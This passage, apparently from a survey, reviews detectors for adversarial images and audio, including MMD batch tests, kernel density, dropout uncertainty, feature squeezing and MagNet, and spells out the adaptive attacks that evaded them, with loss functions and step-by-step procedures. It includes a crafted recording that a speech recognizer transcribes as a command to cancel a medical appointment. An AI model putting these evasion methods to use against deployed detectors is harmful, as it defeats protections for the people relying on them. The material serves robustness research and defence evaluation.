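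Li and Li (2016) applied the same analysis to the classifier's inner layers. Each layer has its own simple linear classifier, and the system accepts an image only if every one of these stages accepts it. Since any stage can reject an image, each must have almost no false positives. In Li and Li's tests on ImageNet, using an early attack, the first stage caught 80% of adversarial images without flagging any natural ones. Carlini and Wagner retrained the system on images from their own attack, which was not designed to evade the detector. The first stage then caught 62% of adversarial digits but also flagged 37% of natural ones, and the full cascade flagged 92% of natural digits and 98% of natural CIFAR-10 images.

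### Comparing two sets of images

Grosse and colleagues, who also proposed the extra "adversarial" class, designed a test for whole batches of inputs. They expected adversarial examples to follow a different distribution from normal inputs because the classifier would otherwise classify them correctly. A suitable test will detect any such difference with enough examples, but this argument doesn't limit how many it needs, so they measured the number.

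Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares two sets through a kernel, a function k that scores how similar two images are. They chose the Gaussian kernel, which is 1 for identical images and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. For images x from one set and y from the other,

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 · average k(x, y).

If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. A permutation test decides how large a value is suspicious:

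1. Compute the MMD between a set of known natural images and the incoming batch.
2. Mix the two sets, split them again at random, and compute the MMD of the new pair.
3. Repeat step 2 many times, and flag the batch if its original value exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test used by Grosse and colleagues has a false positive rate of about 5%. On MNIST, it flagged batches of 50 fast gradient sign images or 100 JSMA images in all 200 trials. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit went undetected even in batches of 500. The test also cannot identify which inputs in a batch are adversarial, and it responds to harmless changes. The MMD was 0.11 for unmodified digits, 0.60 for digits with the larger of two fast gradient sign perturbations, and 1.02 for digits that had only been blurred.

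Carlini and Wagner repeated the test with their own attack. The test missed a batch of 100 adversarial digits, and on CIFAR-10 it missed a batch of 10,000, the whole test set. They concluded that statistical tests would need significant changes to detect adversarial examples.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, reproduced the test's failure on CIFAR-10 and gave three reasons for it. A Gaussian kernel on raw pixels gives equal weight to all differences instead of more weight to those that separate the distributions. Nobody had tuned the kernel's width. The shuffling step also assumes the inputs are independent, which is untrue if, for example, an attacker makes several versions of one image. Their own test compares values from the classifier's second-to-last layer, tunes the kernel on part of the incoming batch, and uses a resampling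 method that allows for dependence. With batches of 500 images and an L-infinity limit of 8/255, it detected six kinds of attack more often than the earlier tests.

The defender tunes the kernel on the incoming batch, so an attacker cannot know it in advance. Gao and colleagues therefore aimed their adaptive attacks at a kernel with fixed settings. The test still detected the resulting images, but the attacks look weak. When the attack only minimized the test statistic, 89% of its images fooled the classifier, compared with 61% when it also optimized for misclassification. Adding that objective should not have lowered the rate, so the optimization probably failed.

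### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, proposed two tests that work on single images. The first is a density estimate, meant to catch adversarial images that are far from the natural images of the class the network assigns them. The second measures the network's uncertainty and is meant to catch adversarial images that are close to those natural images but in a region where the network has little basis for choosing a class, such as near the boundary between two classes.

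The density test works in the feature space of the last hidden layer, where classes form simpler groups than they do in pixels. Let φ(x) be the values of that layer for image x, t the class the classifier chose, and X_t the training images of that class. The estimated density is

KDE(x) = (1/|X_t|) · Σ exp( −‖φ(x) − φ(s)‖² / σ² ), summed over all s in X_t.

Each training image adds nearly 1 if it is close to x and nearly 0 if it is far away, and the bandwidth σ sets what counts as close. The detector flags x if the density is below a threshold. Carlini and Wagner's paper prints the formula without the minus sign, which would give the most distant images the most weight.

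Feinman and colleagues combined both scores using a logistic regression, which learned their weights from adversarial examples. The detector's AUC was 0.93 on MNIST, 0.86 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. The images it was supposed to accept included some with random noise as large as the adversarial perturbations, so it wasn't just reacting to noise.

The density test alone caught Carlini and Wagner's adversarial examples on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, where 80% of adversarial images had a higher density than the originals, the opposite of what the test assumes. Feinman and colleagues had reported that density fell for 92% of CIFAR-10 images under a Carlini-Wagner attack, but they had used the version that minimizes the number of changed pixels. Its perturbations had a mean L2 size of 2.70, many times what the L2 version needs. Low density was a feature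 of these large perturbations and not of the smaller ones.

On MNIST, evading the test took an adaptive attack. Carlini and Wagner added a second loss to their usual one and minimized

‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ₂(x′) ), with ℓ₂(x′) = max( −log KDE(x′) − m, 0 ),

where m is the median of −log KDE over the training images. The new loss is zero once the adversarial image has a higher density than half of them. The logarithm helps the descent, because the density itself shrinks exponentially with distance and would give almost no gradient far from the training data. The attack has two stages:

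1. Run the ordinary attack to get an image that fools the classifier. The detector usually catches it.
2. Start from that image, choose a new constant c, and minimize the full expression until the detector accepts the result.

Because the attack has separate stages, it can use one value of c to fool the classifier and another to fool the detector. To save time, the attack estimated the density from 100 random training images instead of all of them.

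The mean perturbation rose from 2.05 on an unprotected network to 3.81, enough that people can begin to notice something odd about the digits. This was the largest increase that any of the ten detectors caused on MNIST. Carlini and Wagner think the test works better on MNIST because it behaves much like a nearest-neighbour classifier on the network's features, and a similar method was already known to make MNIST harder to attack. Keeping the defender's data secret did not help. The attack worked equally well, with the same perturbation, when the defender used 95% of the training data and the attacker estimated density from the other 5%.

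### Dropout uncertainty

Dropout is a training method that switches off random units of a network at each step. Feinman and colleagues leave it on when the network is in use, so that every run uses a slightly different network. Earlier theoretical work had shown that such runs approximate a Bayesian model, which considers many plausible networks at once and is unsure where they disagree. If Fᵣ(x) is the list of class probabilities from run r, the uncertainty over L runs is

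U(x) = (1/L) · Σ ‖Fᵣ(x)‖² − ‖ (1/L) · Σ Fᵣ(x) ‖².

U is the variance of each class's probability across the runs, added up over the classes. If all the runs agree, U is zero. With two classes, if half the runs are certain of the first and half are certain of the second, the formula's first term is 1 and its second term is 0.5, so U is 0.5. The detector flags images with high U.

Feinman and colleagues ran two versions of a many-step attack, one that stopped as soon as the classifier was wrong and one that continued well past that point. On CIFAR-10, uncertainty rose for 83% of images under the first version but only 4% under the second. By continuing the attack, an attacker could therefore make the network more certain of the altered image than of the natural one. The density test could still catch the second version, since density fell for 99% of images under that version.

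Carlini and Wagner found that dropout detected 75% of their attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker didn't know about the defense. It still detected 60% of the images from their first adaptive attack, which targeted the combined function G, because U is computed from probabilities instead of logits.

The attack that worked never computes U. Carlini and Wagner sampled K versions of the network, each with a fixed pattern of switched-off units, and added up the usual logit losses:

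ℓ′(x′) = ℓ(x′ on network 1) + … + ℓ(x′ on network K).

If all K networks put the image in the target class, other random versions of the network probably will too, so the runs agree and the uncertainty U is small. This attack succeeded 98% of the time. The mean perturbation rose from 2.05 to 3.68 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, which was still too small to see.

The increase is large because an image that fools many random networks has to be nearly as robust as one that transfers to a network the attacker can't inspect. On CIFAR-10, transferable examples need about four times the perturbation of ordinary ones. Digits made to evade one dropout network also fooled another, trained on different data, 90% of the time. Increasing the perturbation by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%. Hiding the network's parameters therefore helped the defender little. Carlini and Wagner count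 this result in favour of dropout, because dropout made an attack with full access to the network nearly as hard as one without.

### The score after ten detectors

Six of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's study performed much worse than their designers had believed, even against an attacker unaware of them. Against an attacker with full knowledge, five made the system no more robust, three made it slightly more robust, and two helped only on simple datasets. Carlini and Wagner don't list which detectors fall in each group, and dropout fits none of the groups well, since its largest effect was on CIFAR-10. They call dropout the only defense they did not completely break, and they consider randomization the most promising direction for further work.

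Detectors that used a second network were the least effective. Detectors that worked on raw pixels also failed, sometimes even against weak attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner found no property that all adversarial examples share and natural images lack. Their results removed the evidence for every candidate proposed up to then, but did not prove that no such property exists.

Besides asking for true and false positive rates, they made four recommendations to anyone proposing a defense:

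- Use strong attacks. The inventors of the fast gradient sign method meant it to show how linear neural networks are, not to produce good attacks, and most detectors that caught it failed against better ones.
- Attack the detector itself. The tester should write a function that is lowest when an image fools both the classifier and the detector, then minimize it with a strong many-step attack.
- Test on more than MNIST. Kernel density was among the best defenses there and useless on CIFAR-10.
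- Release the code. The designers of seven of the ten detectors had not done so, even after Carlini and Wagner contacted them.

### Which kind of uncertainty?

Since dropout had held up best, later researchers looked more closely at what it measures. Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, separate two reasons for a network to be unsure. The image may be ambiguous, like a digit halfway between 1 and 7 (aleatoric uncertainty), or it may be unlike anything in the training data (epistemic uncertainty). Only the second should point to an attack. Let pᵣ be the class probabilities from run r, p̄ their average over the runs, and H the entropy, which is highest when all classes are equally likely. The predictive entropy H(p̄) mixes the two kinds. The mutual information,

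I = H(p̄) − average H(pᵣ),

isolates the second. If every run gives a cat and a dog 50% each, the entropy is at its maximum and I is zero. If half the runs are certain of a cat and half of a dog, the entropy is the same but I is at its maximum. Smith and Gal show that the dropout variance U is, apart from a constant factor, the first term of a series for I, which may explain why it had worked.

They tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs. Against a many-step attack that changed the label of 90% of the images, mutual information had an AUC of 0.73 and entropy had one of 0.07. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the network was nearly always more certain of adversarial images than of natural ones. A defender could reverse the test and flag images the network is too certain about, but attackers can control how certain the network is. Hendrycks and Gimpel had already made CIFAR-10 attacks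 whose output probabilities were about as concentrated as those for natural images. This worked for 83% of images, although the mean perturbation rose from 0.43 to 1.38.

Mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so an attack that makes this prediction confident lowers both. Carlini and Wagner's summed loss does this. Smith and Gal also found "holes" in dropout's uncertainty estimates. They used a generative network to arrange MNIST-like images on a plane and plotted the mutual information at each point. The uncertainty estimates were reasonable near real digits, but farther out the network confidently classified meaningless shapes in some regions. Combining several separately trained dropout networks removed some of the holes. Smith and Gal left new attacks that exploit the holes, and better defenses against them, to later work.

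The best uncertainty measure also depends on the attack, which a defender doesn't know when choosing the measure. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) reports that epistemic measures were worse than total and aleatoric ones at detecting images made with the fast gradient sign method, but were the best at detecting those made with projected gradient descent.

In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) searched for the smallest perturbation that made a model more than 95% confident in the wrong class and no more uncertain than it had been about the original input. Uncertainty in a Bayesian neural network changes too abruptly for this search, so they ran it on a Gaussian process classifier, a smoother kind of Bayesian model. Each task was to distinguish two classes, either spam and non-spam, two digits,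 or two types of clothing.

Every attack succeeded, although the confidence often ended just short of the goal, at about 94.8%. On the digits, requiring low uncertainty as well as high confidence barely increased the perturbation. For telling 3 from 8, the mean rose from 0.029 to 0.030. The examples also transferred to a Bayesian neural network, which misclassified many of them with high confidence and low uncertainty. By contrast, misclassified Carlini-Wagner examples made on an ordinary network had high uncertainty, as the defense assumes, so a detector tested only on those would have seemed to work. The models were small, with 750 training examples for the Gaussian process, but the result contradicts the assumption that a Bayesian model is always uncertain when it is wrong.

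### Uncertainty across a batch

Zhou, Tian and colleagues combine uncertainty with the two-sample test in *USAD* (2026). They argue that MMD mainly compares where two sets of images are centred in feature space and largely misses how spread out they are. Their detector, Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection, measures two other differences between the incoming batch and a set of natural images.

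The first statistic, the variance discrepancy, compares how spread out the two sets are. A Gaussian kernel on the classifier's features measures the similarity between images, and a set's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. The discrepancy is the squared difference between the two spreads. The second statistic compares how stable the features are under noise. The detector adds small random noise to each image several times, summarizes the resulting changes in its features as a covariance matrix, and computes the MMD between the two sets of matrices. Zhou and colleagues expect adversarial images to be less stable because they tend to lie near decision boundaries.

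The final score is vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v, where v is the pair of discrepancies and Σ is their covariance matrix on natural batches. This weighting avoids counting the same evidence twice. A permutation test sets the threshold, and Zhou and colleagues prove that a batch from the same distribution as the natural images triggers a false alarm at most 5% of the time. A harmless change in the kind of images users send can still trigger the alarm more often.

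On CIFAR-10, against projected gradient descent with a perturbation limit of 4/255, the detector flagged every batch of 10 adversarial images, while Gao and colleagues' test flagged 29%. Zhou and colleagues then changed the attack to raise the classifier's loss and lower the detector's score at the same time. They adapted it in the same way to each of the two measures used alone.

| Share of batches flagged | Ordinary attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 10 images | Adaptive attack, 20 images | Adaptive attack, 50 images |
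|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance discrepancy alone | 100% | 19% | 33% | 61% |
| Stability measure alone | 49% | 39% | 71% | 91% |
| Both combined | 100% | 82% | 99.8% | 100% |

Much like the single-image tests of 2017, the variance discrepancy was an almost perfect detector until an attack targeted it. The combination held up far better, but it was tested with its designers' own attack, and a stronger one may exist.

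An attacker can also hide adversarial images among natural ones. With the ordinary attack and batches of 50 images, the combined detector flagged 90% of batches containing 20 adversarial images but only 35% of those containing 10. An attacker who also used the adaptive attack would presumably evade detection more often. Zhou and colleagues prove that the detection rate approaches 100% as batches grow, but only if the adversarial images differ from natural ones in spread or stability. An adaptive attacker tries to remove both differences.

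## Feature squeezing and other consistency checks

A small adversarial perturbation often stops working if the image is then altered slightly. Consistency checks use this by running the classifier on the input and on an altered copy, and flagging the input if the two outputs differ too much. The stability measure in Zhou and colleagues' batch test relies on the same tendency, but a consistency check works on single images and needs no adversarial examples for training.

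The best-known check is feature squeezing, which Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) introduced in *Feature Squeezing*. They argue that images hold far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the extra detail gives attackers more ways to change an image. A squeezer is a simple operation that removes some of it.

### Squeezers and scores

Xu and colleagues use three kinds of squeezer:

- Colour-depth reduction rounds each pixel to one of a few evenly spaced values. With i bits there are 2^i values, so the squeezer multiplies the pixel by 2^i − 1, rounds, and divides again. At 3 bits, 0.40 becomes 2.8, then 3, then 3/7, or about 0.43. This erases small changes spread over many pixels.
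- Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the median of a small window around it. A lone white pixel in a black area disappears, so this works against attacks that change a few pixels a lot.
- Non-local means looks for similar patches across a wider area and averages them. Noise tends to cancel out, while edges survive.

A squeezer would be easy to exploit if the system didn't compare its predictions before and after squeezing. If the system rounded every pixel to black or white before classifying, an attacker could submit an image made only of the values 0.49 and 0.51. The image would look plain grey to a person, but rounding could turn it into any black-and-white picture the attacker chose. Comparing the two predictions would expose this trick.

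If F(x) is the list of class probabilities for image x, and s(x) is the squeezed copy, the score is

score(x) = the maximum, over all squeezers s, of ‖F(x) − F(s(x))‖₁.

The L1 norm ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences between the two lists. It is 0 when they are identical and 2 when each assigns all its probability to a different class. Because the detector takes the maximum, one effective squeezer is enough to catch an attack, but a natural image's score also comes from whichever squeezer changes its prediction most. The defender sets the threshold using only natural images, so that at most 5% of them score above it.

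The following invented example has three classes (cat, dog and truck), two squeezers and a threshold of 1.14, the value Xu and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. All four images show a cat.

| Image | Original | Reduced colour depth | Smoothed | L1 distances | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.88, 0.09, 0.03 | 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 | 0.04 and 0.40 | accepted |
| Ordinary attack | 0.03, 0.95, 0.02 | 0.10, 0.87, 0.03 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.16 and 1.60 | flagged |
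| Stronger attack | 0.01, 0.98, 0.01 | 0.02, 0.96, 0.02 | 0.15, 0.80, 0.05 | 0.04 and 0.36 | accepted |
| Unsure attack | 0.40, 0.55, 0.05 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 | 0.10 and 0.90 | accepted |

The ordinary attack fails because smoothing changes the label from "dog" back to "cat". The stronger attack is still labeled "dog" after smoothing, and its score is lower than the natural image's. In the last row, smoothing still changes the label, but the classifier's confidence in "dog" was not very high to begin with, so the distance stays below the threshold.

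### Detection without an adaptive attacker

Xu and colleagues tested the detector against up to eleven attacks per dataset, none of them designed to evade it. Each detection rate below comes from about 50 images that fooled the classifier. The targeted attacks used two choices of target class, so their detection rates are given as ranges.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, untargeted | 100% | 21% | 43% |
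| Many-step fast gradient sign, untargeted | 98% | 55% | 64% |
| DeepFool (seeks the nearest class boundary), untargeted | not tested | 77% | 79% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L-infinity | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, L2 | 100% | 100% | 91–100% |
| Carlini-Wagner, fewest pixels | 91–94% | 98–100% | 98–100% |
| JSMA | 100% | 84–88% | not tested |
| All attacks together | 98.2% | 84.5% | 85.9% |
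| False positive rate | 4.0% | 4.9% | 8.3% |
| Threshold | 0.0029 | 1.14 | 1.21 |

Squeezing a handwritten digit hardly changes the classifier's prediction, so the detection threshold for MNIST can be tiny. The threshold for CIFAR-10 has to be higher because squeezing a small photograph often changes the prediction. The smoothing filter alone cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 94.8% to 89.3%. At stricter settings, the detection rate fell to 79% on MNIST, with 0.4% false positives, and to 62% on CIFAR-10, with 1.3%.

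The oldest and simplest attacks were the hardest to catch on the colour datasets. In Xu and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10, the detector missed 45% of the many-step fast gradient sign images but almost none of the L-infinity Carlini-Wagner images, even though the fast gradient sign images had smaller perturbations under both norms. These results don't fully support their suspicion that the older attacks make larger perturbations than the squeezers can undo. The three untargeted attacks had the lowest detection rates. An untargeted attack may tend to end in a class that the squeezed copy also resembles.

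A month after first describing the method, the same team published a short note, *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017). It reports detecting Carlini-Wagner attacks, the strongest then known, with 98.8% accuracy on MNIST and 87.5% on CIFAR-10.

### Raising the attack's confidence

A classifier given only squeezed images acts as a second model, and adversarial examples transfer between models more often when the attack's confidence parameter κ is high. Xu and colleagues had used κ = 10. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (Sharma and Chen, 2018) used a higher κ against the same classifiers and thresholds, with an attack that made no use of the detector. The table gives its results for untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on 100 images from each dataset.

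| Dataset | κ | Fooled classifier and detector | Mean L2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 0% | 1.96 |
| MNIST | 20 | 15% | 2.47 |
| MNIST | 30 | 64% | 3.02 |
| MNIST | 40 | 87% | 3.59 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 32% | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 30 | 78% | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 96% | 1.42 |
| CIFAR-10 | 70 | 100% | 2.83 |

They also ran a variant called EAD, which adds a penalty on the L1 size of the perturbation, the sum of all the pixel changes. This favours changing fewer pixels. On MNIST at κ = 20, EAD succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 15% for the original attack, and its L2 perturbations were only slightly larger. On CIFAR-10 the two attacks did about equally well.

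The detector fails the first stage of Carlini and Wagner's order of testing because an attacker who is unaware of it can evade it. It does make the attacker change the image more. On CIFAR-10, raising the success rate from 32% to 96% took about five times the perturbation. Sharma and Chen judge that the altered images still look close to the originals, except in many-step fast gradient sign attacks on MNIST, which reached 100% success only with obvious distortion.

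### Attacking the squeezers directly

An attacker who knows about the detector can do better than one who doesn't. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) first attacked each squeezer on its own, using untargeted Carlini-Wagner attacks on about 100 images per dataset.

The attackers added the median filter to the classifier as an extra layer and attacked the combined model. Every attack succeeded, and the perturbations were no larger than without the filter. On CIFAR-10, they measured 0.205 with the filter and 0.214 without it. On MNIST, a 5-by-5 filter made the classifier easier to fool, and the mean perturbation fell from 1.38 to 0.61.

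Colour-depth reduction is harder because rounding destroys the gradient. Moving a pixel from 0.20 to 0.21 changes nothing after rounding, so gradient descent gets no direction. He and colleagues worked around this as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus a random perturbation.
2. Run the attack on the classifier without rounding.
3. After every step, round the current image and check whether the classifier gets the rounded version wrong too.
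4. Repeat from new random starts, and keep the closest success.

This method relies on chance, but it worked for every image. The mean perturbation rose from 1.38 to 3.86 on MNIST with pixels rounded to black or white, and from 0.214 to 0.945 on CIFAR-10 with 3-bit colour.

For the combined detector, they ran two copies of the classifier side by side, one on the image and one on the smoothed image, and gave the gradients from both equal weight. In outline the attack minimizes

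‖x′ − x‖² + c · ( ℓ(x′) + ℓ(median(x′)) ),

where ℓ is the loss for fooling the classifier. The rounded copy contributes no gradient. The attack only uses it to compute the detector's score, and keeps an image if the score is below 0.3076, the threshold Xu and colleagues had used in an earlier version. (Xu and colleagues, who later ran the code, describe the attack a little differently, as adding a penalty on the L1 distance itself.) The attack succeeded on every image in both datasets.

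| Mean L2 size | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 1.38 | 0.214 |
| Colour-depth reduction alone | 3.86 | 0.945 |
| Combined detector | 4.76 | 0.601 |

On CIFAR-10, the adversarial images had a mean score of 0.168 and the natural ones 0.225, so the attacks looked less suspicious than the originals by the detector's measure. The attack on the combined detector also needed a smaller perturbation there than the attack on rounding alone. This is strange, because an image that gets past the combined detector must nearly always fool the classifier after rounding too, so the attack on rounding alone should have needed no larger a perturbation. Its figure of 0.945 therefore probably reflects the unreliability of the search more than the strength of the squeezer.

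On MNIST, the combined detector more than tripled the perturbation an attack needed, a larger relative increase than any of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested caused. Most of the increase comes from the digits being almost purely black and white. A changed pixel survives rounding only if it crosses the midpoint, which usually means moving it by nearly 0.5.

Attackers no longer need to rely on random restarts. Tramèr and colleagues describe two standard tools. Backward pass differentiable approximation runs the real operation when computing the classifier's answer, but replaces it with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient. The stand-in can often return the image unchanged if the real operation only cleans up the image. Expectation over transformation handles random operations by averaging the gradient over many random draws. In tests with both tools, *DRIFT* (2025) found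 that JPEG compression and BaRT, a defense that applies random series of transformations, kept almost no robust accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 4/255.

### The reply, and random squeezing

Xu and colleagues ran He and colleagues' attack on their own MNIST classifier, with the much stricter threshold of 0.0029. The attack succeeded on 68% of images when untargeted, 44% when aimed at the next digit up and 24% when aimed at the least likely digit. It took about 20 seconds per image, roughly 60 times as long as the ordinary attack.

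These rates probably reflect a weak attack more than a strong detector. The attack had no limit on perturbation size, and Athalye and colleagues list success below 100% without such a limit as one sign of a failed attack. Sharma and Chen's attack used no knowledge of the detector, yet at κ = 40 its success rate was 87% when untargeted and 100% when targeting the least likely digit.

Xu and colleagues mainly object that an attack's success means little if the image no longer looks like the original digit. When they clipped the perturbations to 0.3 per pixel, a common limit for MNIST, the targeted attacks never succeeded and the untargeted one succeeded 1% of the time. But clipping a finished perturbation is a weak test, because the attack had not searched for images within that limit. They also ran this experiment only on MNIST, where rounding pixels to black or white is unusually effective.

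One suggested further protection is to randomize the rounding cutoff. Instead of fixing it at 0.5, the detector draws it from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.0625. An attacker can respond by making each image work at cutoffs of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6.

| Attack success on MNIST | Untargeted | Next digit | Least likely digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cutoff | 68% | 44% | 24% |
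| Random cutoff, same attack | 17% | 16% | 8% |
| Random cutoff, attack on three cutoffs | 47% | 35% | 29% |

The improved attack recovered much of the loss but needed larger perturbations. The mean perturbation for the untargeted version rose from 2.80 to 3.63. When the target was the least likely digit, the improved attack did better than the first attack had without any randomness, which again suggests that the first attack had missed adversarial images it could have found.

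### Combining weak detectors

Feature squeezing combines several weak tests, and He and colleagues wanted to know whether such combinations are strong in general. They attacked two others.

Abbasi and Gagné's ensemble of specialists has one classifier for all the classes and others that each cover a subset, chosen according to which classes attacks tend to confuse. Disagreement among the classifiers is treated as a sign of an attack. Warren He and colleagues attacked the ensemble by summing the usual loss over every classifier that could output the target class. On MNIST, all their adversarial images got a unanimous vote for the wrong class, with a mean perturbation of 2.50, 81% more than for a single classifier.

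They then combined Gong's detector, Metzen's detector and Feinman's kernel density test, and flagged an image if any of the three did. Carlini and Wagner's function G also works against this combination if the detector's logit is replaced with the highest of the three detectors' logits. On CIFAR-10, the mean perturbation rose from 0.11 to 0.18, which is still too small to see.

He and colleagues attribute the combination's weakness to transfer between detectors. Images made to evade Gong's detector also evaded Metzen's 43% of the time, and images made to evade Metzen's also evaded Gong's 51% of the time. More than 90% of both sets got past kernel density, but that test barely worked on CIFAR-10 anyway. Images made to evade kernel density got past the other two only about 20% of the time. Transfer therefore helps the attacker but doesn't fully explain the failure. The combination also failed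 because a single optimization can evade three detectors almost as easily as one.

### Blurred images and half-finished sentences

One of the ten detectors in Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study is a simpler relative of feature squeezing. Li and Li blurred each image by replacing every pixel with the mean of the 3-by-3 square around it, then classified the result. They themselves called the method "overly simplistic". Blurring restored the correct classification for 80% of low-confidence adversarial images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack, and an attacker unaware of the blur needed about three times the perturbation to survive it reliably. However, a 3-by-3 mean is a convolution with fixed weights, so Carlini and Wagner treated the blur as an extra first layer of the network and attacked F(blur(x)), with no increase in the mean perturbation.

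A speech recognizer uses the context of a whole recording, so an attack tuned to the whole recording may fail when the recognizer is given only part of it. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, detect such attacks by transcribing the first half of a recording and comparing the result with the first half of the full transcript. One natural recording began "then good bye said the rats", and its first half alone was transcribed as "then good bye said the raps". The first half of an adversarial recording, transcribed in full as "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", gave "he goes cancer". The detector's AUC was 0.93 on one speech dataset and 0.94 on another.

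Yang and colleagues also tried adaptive attacks. The most effective one added a second loss, which pushed the transcript of the recording's first half towards the first half of the target phrase. This cut the detector's AUC to 0.61 when the attacker knew where the recording would be split. When the split point was random, between 20% and 80% of the way through, the AUC was 0.89 against an attack prepared for the midpoint and 0.79 against one prepared for three points.

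Tramèr and colleagues thought this attack was nearly right, but suspected a fault in how it had been run, because it sometimes failed despite having no limit on perturbation size. They wrote their own version with two losses:

- the full recording should produce the target phrase t;
- the opening part should produce the first l characters of t, where l is the length of the opening part's current transcript.

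The second loss uses t rather than the current transcript of the full recording, because that transcript is still wrong during the attack and would make the two losses conflict. To handle the random dividing point, they ran the attack with dividing points at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording at once, and the results also worked for points in between. Every attack produced the target phrase and evaded the detector. The median L-infinity perturbation was 46, on a scale of 65,536 levels, compared with 41 without the detector.

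### Consistency checks in 2026

Recent detectors still use altered copies of the input, usually as one signal among several. *TriScore* (2026) presents a test for inputs unlike the training data. Part of the test checks whether the prediction stays the same when the image is flipped or slightly cropped, which was true for 86% to 97% of natural images. The paper also reports a 40-step attack on the full test with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. The attack fooled each classifier at least 99.7% of the time. With the detector set to a 5% false positive rate, the attack evaded it 85% to 99% of the time, depending on the classifier.

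Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, apply the idea to models in the style of CLIP. Such a model places images and texts in one shared space and classifies an image by finding the closest caption, such as "a photo of a dog". An attack has to move the image towards the wrong caption, and this may disturb its distances to unrelated texts as well. The detector measures how similar the image is to 70 general texts in seven categories, among them animals, food and scenes. It then condenses the results into 43 numbers:

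- how strongly, and how evenly, the image matches each category;
- whether texts with similar meanings get similar scores;
- how far the scores are from those of natural images;
- how much everything changes if the image is shifted, blurred or given a different contrast.

A small network trained on natural and adversarial images uses these numbers to classify each input as one or the other. The last group, the consistency check, improved detection more than any other single group. In one test on CIFAR-10, the category scores alone caught 74% of attacks at a 5% false positive rate. Adding the consistency check raised this to 88%, and using all the groups together raised it to 93%.

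Against attacks that ignored the detector, the AUC was between 0.91 and nearly 1 across three datasets and three models. It stayed above 0.90 when the detector was trained only on projected gradient descent attacks and tested on others. On two of the datasets, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also ran attacks that took the detector into account. The mean AUC was then 0.79 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on STL-10, a similar collection with larger images. Four detectors based on distances or densities in the model's feature space had lower means, between 0.65 and 0.75.

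The paper gives no true positive rate for these attacks. It also doesn't describe their loss function, so it is hard to judge how much further a better loss function would lower the score.

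## MagNet and detectors based on reconstruction or likelihood

Natural images should lie near a thin surface, called the data manifold, because they vary in far fewer ways than they have pixels. Handwritten digits, for example, differ mainly in their slant, thickness and the shape of their loops. The kernel density test looked for this surface in the classifier's feature space. Other detectors use a model trained on natural images to reconstruct an input or estimate its probability, and flag inputs that the model reconstructs badly or assigns a low probability.

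Such a detector needs no adversarial examples for training. However, it can stop an attacker who knows about it only if the model has learned the surface accurately and the classifier makes almost no mistakes on that surface.

### How MagNet works

In *MagNet*, Meng and Chen (2017) give two reasons why classifiers fail on adversarial images. An image may lie far from the manifold of normal images, where the classifier should reject it but can't, or just off the manifold, where the classifier generalizes poorly. MagNet uses detectors to reject distant images and a "reformer" to move nearby ones towards the manifold.

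Both components are autoencoders, networks that learn to copy their input to their output through a simpler inner representation. Because MagNet's autoencoders train only on natural images, they should copy other images less well. The first type of detector measures the reconstruction error

E(x) = ‖x − AE(x)‖,

where AE(x) is the autoencoder's copy of x. Meng and Chen use both the L1 norm and the L2 norm, which gives more weight to large differences. They set each threshold using natural images, allowing 0.1% false positives per detector on MNIST and 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

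Some adversarial images have small reconstruction errors, so on CIFAR-10 MagNet also compares the classifier's probabilities for x and AE(x). This works like feature squeezing with the autoencoder as the squeezer, but it measures the difference by the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If P and Q are the two lists of probabilities and M is their average, then

JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ).

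The divergence is zero when the lists are identical. It is also nearly zero when the classifier is very confident in the same class both times, which can hide a real change. Suppose there are two classes, and the top class's logit is 20 higher than the other's on the image and 8 higher on the copy. Softmax gives the top class probabilities of 0.999999998 and 0.9997. Meng and Chen therefore divide the logits by a temperature T before the softmax. With T = 10, the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.69. They use one detector with T = 10 and another with T = 40, each allowed 1% false positives.

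If any detector's score exceeds its threshold, MagNet refuses the input. Otherwise, the reformer replaces x with AE(x), and the classifier labels the copy.

### MagNet's original results

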